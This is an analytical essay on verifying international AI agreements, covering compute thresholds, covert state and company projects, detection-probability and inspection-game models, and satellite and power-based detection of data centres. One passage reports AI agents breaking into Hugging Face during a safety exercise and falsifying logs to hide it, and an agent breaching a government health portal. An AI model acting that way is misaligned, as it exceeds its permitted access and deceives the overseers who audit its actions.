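# Secret AI development in private companies and state facilities, and what it means for international AI agreements

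## What an AI agreement would have to check

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit states to limiting how capable AI systems become, how fast they advance, or how people use them. The proposals come mostly from researchers who fear that a system far more intelligent than humans could escape human control or give the country that owns it a decisive military lead. As of late November 2026, no such limit binds the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

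Rivalry explains much of that, but there is also a practical obstacle. A government that stops its own work while its rival continues in secret may end up worse off than with no agreement. So before it gives anything up, it will want to know whether it could catch the other side cheating. That depends a good deal on what the agreement forbids.

### What the limits could cover

A training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data, is the easiest thing to quantify. Engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations, and an agreement could set a "compute threshold", a fixed number of operations that no run may exceed. Compute here means the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Its usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak performance of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.

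Thresholds appeal to people who draft agreements because breaking one as high as 10^26 operations takes a large building full of expensive hardware, or several. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, in a number format common in training, so a run of that size would occupy about 13,000 of them for three months at full speed. Eight chips at full speed would need about four centuries. Real runs need perhaps two or three times as many chips as these figures suggest, because chips never work at their peak for long.

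An agreement could also regulate data centres directly, by requiring owners to register them or capping the number of chips at each site. Or it could restrict deployment, meaning the use of a finished model. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that Washington and Beijing talk next about what developers must do before they release a system. Outsiders can see a public release, but it is much harder for them to see internal deployment, where a company uses a model in-house and never puts it on sale.

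In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that a durable halt would have to cover research, because better algorithms and data would continue to advance AI under a cap on compute alone. But research would be hard to check, since a lot of useful work needs very little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10^21 operations, which eight H100s could in principle perform in a day and a half.

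Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". This is his judgement; he knows of no method that could reliably locate every such cluster in the world, and he leaves a proper analysis to others. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to push the frontier eventually has to test at scale, which makes its work easier to notice. Still, a single treaty could easily require a search for warehouses of chips in one clause and a search for a few machines in a back room in another.

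### What it means to verify a limit

Verification covers the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. Scher uses "verification" more broadly than arms controllers usually do, to include measures that make cheating less likely.

Checking often starts from a declaration, in which each party lists its relevant sites, chips and training runs for the other parties or for an international inspectorate. Suppose a government declares forty data centres, and inspectors visit all forty, count the chips and find every figure correct. They now know that the declaration is accurate, but not that it is complete, because an undeclared forty-first data centre would have changed nothing they saw. A declared data centre can also contain undeclared chips, and declared chips can be used for an undeclared training run.

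Completeness is much the harder claim to test, because the inspector has no address to visit and may be looking for something that does not exist. Testing it means looking for covert projects, which are AI development that an agreement forbids and that a state or company hides. Scher sorts 28 candidate verification measures partly along these lines. Whistleblower channels and intelligence gathering are meant to find covert projects, while code reviews, resident auditors and software that monitors chips are meant to supervise declared organisations and hardware. He says some of the 28 are not ready for use and some may turn out to be undesirable.

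### Where diplomacy stands

None of this machinery exists between the United States and China, and so far they have agreed on nothing that would need it. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Trump received President Xi in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Apart from that name, the American and Chinese announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word. Neither government accepted any limit on training, chips or data centres, or any means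 of verification.

Even the line is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state television, argued in a commentary carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel could not rely on spoken promises, and that the two governments should settle deadlines, the information to share, and what happens to a party that fails to report. Such terms would at least create an obligation that a government could violate.

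Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The most specific result was an understanding that a human should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US broadcaster VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is hard to see how anyone could, because the evidence would be inside each side's military command. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting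 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

The summit was separate from the next session of the officials' dialogue, which the September announcements had promised for November. On 24 November, Caixin still described that session as upcoming, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the 27th as the confirmed date. It is unclear whether the session took place or, if so, what it produced.

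The only hard restriction on compute between the two countries is one the US imposes on China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, The Straits Times reported. Few specialists expect a treaty soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

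### States sign, companies build

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for a treaty on a dangerous technology, but they are misleading in one respect, because governments built and owned them. The officials who signed the treaties could therefore give orders to the people who had to comply. The essential ingredients, enriched uranium and plutonium, came from specialised plants that a country builds in small numbers.

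Private companies build the leading AI systems, mostly in commercial data centres, with chips that can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. A state would sign the agreement, but companies hold most of the hardware, staff and knowledge of how the chips are being used, so a government might violate the agreement without knowing it.

In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel can work, each government would need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about an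 incident that OpenAI has not reported to it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, observed that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The same difficulty would arise if inspectors found a forbidden training run on a company's premises.

The division of labour between states and firms may not last. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report from about May 2025, gives the results of a three-hour workshop on whether the US government will lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up a leading team's algorithmic research tenfold. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. A company's training run would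 not qualify just because the White House received daily reports on it and could halt it.

The participants' median estimate averaged 34 per cent, assuming the system first appears in the United States by 2035. The panel had eleven people, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40, and the average 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61. Discussion hardly changed their estimates. The historical data from the organisers did not settle the question either, because the government had led 78 per cent of the past megaprojects in their dataset but only 23 per cent of past AI developments, and the answer depends on which comparison one picks. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the panel was so small and a year and a half of rapid change has followed. But it does suggest that a treaty partner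 would be unwise to plan for only one kind of owner.

A government laboratory that builds the system itself accounts for only 4 of the 34 points. The participants gave 14 points to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a company that the government nationalises midway and 3 to a company that it compels by law. So even if the state is in charge, people who now work for private firms would probably do most of the work, perhaps in the same buildings. The participants also put the chance of military or intelligence control over a government-led project at 46 per cent.

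### Who might cheat

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret project to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project, with strong security and perhaps hidden data centres. Verifiers may not know that the project exists. The second is an established AI developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has the skill to make fast progress but is easy to find and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or a small independent group, possibly with ideological motives, which would probably advance slowly unless it found an entirely new approach to AI.

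Inspectors can agree in advance on access to an established developer, then look for forbidden work inside an organisation they already know. But with a secret state project or a small group, they first have to discover that there is anything to inspect.

A state may also cheat through a company, using a real or sham business to hide forbidden work, a practice known as commercial cover. This matters a great deal for trust. The building, chips and engineers could be the same as those of a company cheating on its own account, for profit or to stay ahead of competitors, but the government's position is different. A company acting alone has to deceive its own government as well as the inspectors, and that government can search its offices, question its staff and prosecute its directors. A company that cheats for its government has to deceive only foreigners. The police who would otherwise investigate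 it can protect it instead, and an employee who reports the project may be prosecuted for betraying a state secret.

A government may also suspect one of its firms and prefer not to look. From abroad, this may for a long time look the same as a firm deceiving its government or a government breaking the treaty itself. A government with a guilty company on its territory will say that it knew nothing, whether or not that is true. The rival then has to decide whether it has found a crime that the other government will punish or a breach of the treaty by that government, and a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences.

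Is forbidden AI work as easy to hide in a company as at a state site? If outsiders often cannot tell whose project they have found, which of each other's promises can states still believe?

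## How the chance of being caught makes a promise believable

A state can more easily believe a rival's promise if the rival would expect to lose by breaking it. That depends on the chance of detection, the gain from a violation that succeeds and the loss from one that fails. A few short formulas show how these combine, using illustrative numbers. There are published estimates of the chance of detecting AI data centres, and those in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) depend heavily on the size of the facility. But nobody can measure what a government expects to gain from cheating.

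### When cheating is a bad bet

Let p be the chance that others detect a violation before it has paid off. G is what the cheat gains if the project succeeds, C is what it loses if they catch it, and keeping the agreement counts as zero. The expected value of a covert project is then

(1 − p) × G − p × C

and this is negative whenever

p > G / (G + C).

If a secret project brings a gain of G = 10 when it goes undetected and a penalty of C = 5 when it is caught, the others need a more than 67 per cent chance of catching it to make the promise believable. If the penalty rises to C = 90, they need only a more than 10 per cent chance. Ticket inspectors on trams similarly check few passengers, but the fine is many times the fare. Weak detection can therefore support a promise if the penalty is heavy and the gain from breaking the promise is modest.

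With AI the temptation may be enormous, if the first country to build a vastly more capable system really would gain the decisive lead that many advocates of a treaty fear. The required p rises quickly with G:

| Gain from success (G) | Required p if C = 5 | Required p if C = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 92% |

Fear of a rival raises the required p, just as greed does. Suppose a state expects to lose 50 if its rival gets ahead in secret, and that it can prevent this loss if its own project succeeds. Success is then worth 60 instead of 10, and with C = 90 the required p rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

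In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would give a country decisive power. He argues that even artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do most kinds of work at least as well as people, would not let a country reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear arsenal or build a perfect defence against it. Even with a huge economic and military lead, he argues, a country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rivals may steal the leader's models, which is another reason to lower G a little. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A treaty has to deter a president who thinks G is 1,000, even if the true figure is nearer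 10.

G can also be lower because the technology is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Pausing is in each state's own interest if both consider that catastrophe bad enough. At that level of risk, even a state certain to win the race would lose on average if it thought the catastrophe six times as bad as a safe victory is good. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, because a small shortcut might then decide the outcome. The paper is a preprint, and its result depends on how leaders perceive the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they found falling behind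 unacceptable.

G and C also differ between a company and a state. A company that cheats for its own benefit gains profit and perhaps survival against its competitors, and risks punishment by its own government. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed, so competition may raise a company's G. A state that cheats gains security, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses as the state's own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. No police force can arrest a state, so its C consists of sanctions, the collapse of the agreement, a rival that starts racing again and possibly sabotage of its data centres. When a state uses a company as cover, the state gets the gain and the company has little to fear at home, so a penalty that would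 stop an ordinary firm may be far too small.

### Detection in time

Detection counts towards p only if it comes early enough. Suppose watchers find a covert project at a constant rate h per year. Over a project of T years,

p = 1 − exp(−hT)

where exp is the exponential function. At h = 0.3, they catch a one-year project 26 per cent of the time and a five-year project 78 per cent of the time. To reach the 67 per cent that G = 10 and C = 5 require, the project would have to last about three years and eight months.

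Governments also need time to respond. If they take a year to confirm a finding, argue about it and act, only discoveries in the first two years of a three-year project come early enough, and p falls from 59 to 45 per cent. A one-year project would finish before they could stop it.

This suggests that an agreement can raise the chance of catching a secret project before it finishes (p) without raising the yearly rate of detection (h). If a limit on chips forces a secret project to spend four years on work that would otherwise take one, p rises from 26 to 70 per cent at the same h.

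Better detection can backfire, though, if it makes the cheat speed up. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that when detection suddenly improves, a state with a hidden weapons programme might pause, retreat or sprint for the bomb. If watchers double h to 0.6 but the cheat responds by finishing in one year instead of five, p drops from 78 to 45 per cent. A sprint might be easier to spot than a slow project, which would offset some of that drop.

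*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how late two firms can learn of each other's progress and still both hold back. The firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research improves at a fixed pace, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, as happens with internal deployment. A firm that speeds up in secret therefore builds a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

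Whether fast detection can prevent a race depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, no detection lag is short enough to prevent one, because each firm prefers to race anyway. At moderate risk, restraint can hold only if the lag stays below a critical length. At high risk, restraint can hold at any lag, because a firm would not benefit from speeding up even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. But racing remains a stable outcome in their model at every lag, so fast detection can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it. They model firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

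### What silence proves

Suppose the watchers find nothing. How far should that reassure a government that began with a suspicion q that its rival was cheating? If there is a covert project, the watchers miss it with probability 1 − p. If there is none, they are bound to find nothing, leaving aside false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion that remains is

q(1 − p) / (1 − qp).

If a government starts with a 30 per cent suspicion of cheating and detects none, its suspicion falls to 18 per cent when p, the chance of detecting cheating, is 0.5, and to 4 per cent when p is 0.9. When p is only 0.1, its suspicion falls to 28 per cent, and it has learned almost nothing.

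How much a clean inspection record reassures also depends on when the suspected project began. At h = 0.3, five years without a detection lower the probability of a secret project that began five years ago from 30 per cent to 9 per cent. The same five years are almost no evidence against a project that began last month, so an inspectorate has to keep inspecting to maintain the same confidence.

A harder problem is that nobody knows p. Allison and Herzog distinguish chance, such as whether a particular intelligence operation succeeds, from ignorance of how good one's methods are. They think new technology is making that ignorance much worse. Nuclear inspectors in the 1980s had a poor idea of their own p. They concentrated on declared sites and largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991.

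Years without a detection are less reassuring when a government does not know how good its detection methods are. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a secret project exists, and its methods have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching such a project each year. After ten years without a detection, its suspicion would fall from 30 per cent to less than a tenth of one per cent. Now suppose the government does not know whether the yearly chance is 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and considers both equally likely. The average is still 50 per cent, but after the same ten years its suspicion would fall only to 7 per cent, because the methods may simply be bad.

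### Many companies and few sites

Watching hundreds of companies is difficult for a different reason: most of the firms a test flags can be honest. Suppose 500 firms have the means to cheat and one does. A test that catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest firms will flag, on average, 0.8 guilty firms and 5 honest ones, so a flagged firm is guilty only about 14 per cent of the time. If the same test covers ten state sites, one of them guilty, a flagged site is guilty about 90 per cent of the time.

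For an inspectorate that can visit firms quietly, 14 per cent is adequate. It would make about six visits and have a four in five chance of finding the cheat. But 14 per cent is far too low to justify accusing a foreign government. If the inspectorate repeats the test every month and the errors are independent each time, it will produce about 60 false alarms a year.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to behave. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the two errors an inspector can make, raising an alarm about someone who obeys and missing someone who does not. If f is the chance that an honest state gets punished, obeying costs it f × C on average, and the condition becomes

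p > (G + fC) / (G + C).

Suppose a country would gain 10 by secretly breaking an AI agreement without being caught, and would lose 90 if it were punished. If only violators are punished, a 10 per cent chance of being caught is enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating. If the country also faces a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly punished when it complies, the required chance of catching a violation rises to 37 per cent, because complying no longer guarantees that it will avoid punishment.

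### Combining several methods

A verifier would use more than one method. If three independent methods each catch 40 per cent of covert projects, all three miss a project about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch about 78 per cent. This is the main reason for optimism about a long list of individually weak methods, such as the 28 that Scher collects.

Detection methods are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. A government that controls the site, the power company and the police could make satellite images, electricity records and informants all less effective, even though they seem like very different sources. Suppose such a government defeats all three methods half the time, and otherwise each catches 80 per cent of violations. Each method then catches 40 per cent overall, but together they catch only about 50 per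 cent, compared with 78 per cent if they were independent. Two intelligence agencies that depend on the same informant have a similar problem.

How a verifier combines tests also matters. Suppose it runs two independent tests of the same quality on each of the 500 firms. If it accuses only firms that fail both, an accused firm is guilty 93 per cent of the time, but the verifier misses the cheat more than a third of the time. If it investigates every firm that fails either test, it catches the cheat 96 per cent of the time but also investigates about ten honest firms. It would make sense to visit firms that fail either test and accuse only those that fail both.

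### Inspectors against cheats who adapt

Treating p as fixed means assuming that the cheat does not study the inspectors' habits. Game theorists dropped that assumption in the 1960s. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) recounts that Dresher and Kuhn, with American and Soviet arms agreements in mind, founded the study of inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces a party that wants to break the rules.

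When inspections follow a timetable, the other party times its cheating to avoid them. If the inspector visits constantly, nobody cheats, so the visits start to look like a waste of money and the inspector cuts them until cheating is worthwhile again. The usual solution is for both sides to act at random. In the simplest version, where a visit always exposes a violation, the inspector visits with probability G / (G + C), the same threshold as before. At exactly that rate, the other party is indifferent between cheating and complying, and it still cheats just often enough to make the visits worth their cost.

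The inspector does better by committing to a random plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that the other party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. This is a reason for a treaty to fix the inspection budget and lottery at the start, so that governments do not decide each year whether inspections still seem necessary. It is also a reason to avoid a small annual quota if everyone can see how many inspections are left, because the deterrent disappears after the last one.

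The chance of being caught also depends on the number of sites. Fifty random visits a year among 500 firms give each firm a 10 per cent chance of a visit. If a visit exposes 80 per cent of violations, the yearly chance of being caught, p, is 8 per cent, just below the level needed to make a promise believable when G = 10 and C = 90. The same fifty visits would cover ten state sites five times each.

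### When knowing more makes racing worse

In all of these examples, better information about a rival helps. Formal work on arms and technology races is less comforting.

States often have reasons to be secretive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) review several models of this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In one, Meirowitz and Sartori find that states keep their military capabilities private to bargain better, even when this makes war more likely. In another, by Bas and Coe, a strong state has imperfect information about a weaker state's weapons programme. Whether it attacks depends more on how close it thinks the programme is to completion than on whether a programme exists. Late detection might therefore lead to a war that earlier detection would have averted through negotiation. Inspections can also expose military secrets along with violations,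 a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman have modelled.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then build their own model of a race between two states for a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. A state's chance of winning depends on how far its remaining performance exceeds its rival's. If the winner has skimped on safety, it may cause a disaster that hurts both states. The researchers compare three situations, in which neither state knows any capability level, each knows only its own, or both know both levels.

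When openness reveals a wide gap between states, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In one worked example with very hostile states, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and full openness becomes riskier than private knowledge once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. When luck plays a larger part, openness is safer. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the better performer always wins, found only that openness increases the danger.

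History offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 accurately showed the Americans that a close rival had just passed them, and it set off the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk if the rivalry is mild but raises it if the rivalry is bitter.

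Inspectors can, to some extent, check compliance without revealing who is ahead. For example, they could confirm that a data centre has stayed below a training limit without publishing how capable its models are.

A firm may also not know whether its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can stop for good, and the other learns of it after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, the firms can keep racing forever, because a firm that stops gains nothing until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by letting each firm suspect that the other will never stop.

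In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. When news of whether a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the firms can still agree to stop together on a set date. If news arrives somewhat faster, each firm does better by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped, so the agreement fails. Only when the average delay is below about 0.56 units does a firm do better by stopping first and counting on the other to follow. The units are abstract and can't be converted into months. Still, the example suggests that at some levels of trust, a moderately good verification system could be worse than either a poor one or a very good one.

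### Where the formulas may fail

Real governments may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game of at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. A government that thinks it is losing may likewise cheat even when p is high enough to deter one that does not. However, taking more risks when behind can be rational in a race, and volunteers in a game decide without the military and legal advice available to governments.

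Even a calculating government acts on its own estimate of the chance of being caught. A secret satellite that would certainly find a covert project won't deter a government that doesn't know about it, but a verifier that explains its methods helps cheats avoid them. Verifiers will have to reveal enough to deter cheating, and it is unclear how much that is.

Neither side knows the other's G or C, which may differ between a president, a military command and the head of a company. A cautious treaty partner would plan for the highest plausible G. G and T can also change during the agreement. As permitted research advances, less work remains to build a forbidden system, so cheating takes less time and p falls. The gain from cheating may start to look more certain at the same time.

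Penalties may be the weakest part of the calculation, because C depends on the punishment that others actually impose. If they punish only one detected violation in five, a nominal C of 90 averages 18, and with G = 10 the required p rises from 10 to 36 per cent. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and evidence from intelligence sources is easy to dispute. The threat to resume racing is more believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hidden lag, when risk is middling, a firm that discovers cheating wants to race anyway, so it has no reason to forgive.

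But resuming the race ends the agreement, and a government will hesitate to do that over a single company's cheating when it cannot tell whether the state behind the company knew. Each time a government hesitates, the next cheater expects a lower C.

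## What a secret project needs and what traces it leaves

To train a large AI model, a secret project needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building, network links, skilled staff and money. Outsiders can observe some of these far more easily than others, and nearly all are easier to observe in a big project. So the chance of detection depends primarily on how much compute the forbidden work requires.

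### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates for the world's largest AI data centres, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has about 1.475 million H100e. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), or about 0.84 kilowatts (kW) per H100e. An earlier edition of the list gave 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e, which is almost the same ratio.

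The ratio varies between sites because an H100e measures performance, and some chips need more electricity than others for the same performance. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 1.27 kW per H100e. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs the company's own Ascend chips, needs about 2.1 kW, based on the estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (170 MW for 81,000 H100e). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the same research, reports that Huawei needs about 113,000 Ascend chips there to match 81,000 H100s. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as the Ascend chips.

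The table below uses 0.85 kW for the newest American chips and 2.1 kW for Huawei's. Its cost column estimates the cost of the newest chips at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The last column gives the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10^26 operations at full speed, which real runs do not sustain.

| Size (H100e) | Power, newest chips | Power, Huawei chips | Cost | Time for 10^26 operations |
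|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 kW | 17 kW | $0.3 million | 400 years |
| 10,000 | 8.5 MW | 21 MW | $0.3 billion | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 85 MW | 210 MW | $3 billion | 12 days |
| 500,000 | 425 MW | 1,050 MW | $16 billion | 2 days |
| 1.5 million | 1,275 MW | 3,150 MW | $48 billion | 19 hours |

A whole site needs about 30 per cent more power than this, mostly for cooling. The smallest cluster uses about as much as one or two home electric-car chargers. The largest, with the newest chips, would need more than a tenth as much power as New York City at peak demand.

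### What outsiders can observe

Governments can also look for hidden projects by counting chips. Nobody can see chips from outside a building, but a handful of companies make nearly all of them, and most sales leave records.

Electricity use is harder to conceal from the company that supplies it. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after dark. But many innocent customers have the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to read the records. It could not detect the load in national statistics either. According to Epoch AI (2025), 30 gigawatts is about 5 per cent of the average load on the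 American grid and 2.5 per cent of the load on China's, so a one-gigawatt site would add less than a tenth of one per cent in China.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Large sites need rows of chillers or cooling towers on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies this equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

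Construction is also easy to notice, and it takes time. The sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025 needed between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt. If a secret project needs a new site, building it gives watchers more time to find the project before it produces results.

Network links probably reveal the least. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but in a single data centre that traffic never leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could limit the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips, allowing enough to answer customers' queries but too little for the groups to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to do this, so it would not work at an undiscovered site.

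Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so monitoring them could help reveal a secret project. Scher thinks the researchers relevant to frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The low end covers technical staff at the leading companies. Including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company would bring the count to tens of millions, but he considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. An intelligence service could plausibly keep a list of that length and notice when people on it stop publishing or move to a remote town. However, Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring researchers may then reveal less, because work done by AI involves no job changes or conversations with journalists.

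Builders, suppliers and local officials also know about a project. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre it was still building in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the plan. The leak is only weak evidence that a forbidden project would leak too, because these people were not exposing a treaty violation and probably risked much less than the staff of a forbidden project would.

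Spending leaves records when the money comes from lenders, shareholders or a local tax office. Few private organisations could spend $16 billion on a data centre without explaining it to somebody, but many companies and government agencies could afford 10,000 H100e, which cost a third of a billion dollars.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI's staff usually learn of a data centre from an announcement, a news story or a social media post, and then look for the site. After learning from the New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

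Cooling units with fans, backup generators in rows and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units also provide the measurement:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. From this, Epoch AI's model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The analysts then convert power to compute by working out which chips the owner probably had at the time, using estimates of chip ownership and assuming that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to use.

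Documents fill some of the gaps. American companies normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and the address, and may even include blueprints.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between about 70 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to detect a site at twice its permitted size, but not one 20 per cent over. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

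The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites with what their owners and local authorities had published. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. At the Colossus data centre in Memphis, local permits covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. After residents complained, its owner began to remove the extra turbines, and by October a satellite image showed 12.

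Estimates of Colossus's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The method can therefore expose a false statement about a known site, at least when the statement is far from the truth.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centres without prior leads, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's experience in Mississippi suggests that searching one county is feasible, but with a secret project, analysts would not know which county to search.

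### What the open search misses

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's database is probably not secret. Epoch AI focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it has not yet added many sites below 100 MW. That interval is also too wide for anyone to subtract the known sites from the world total and treat the remainder as hidden.

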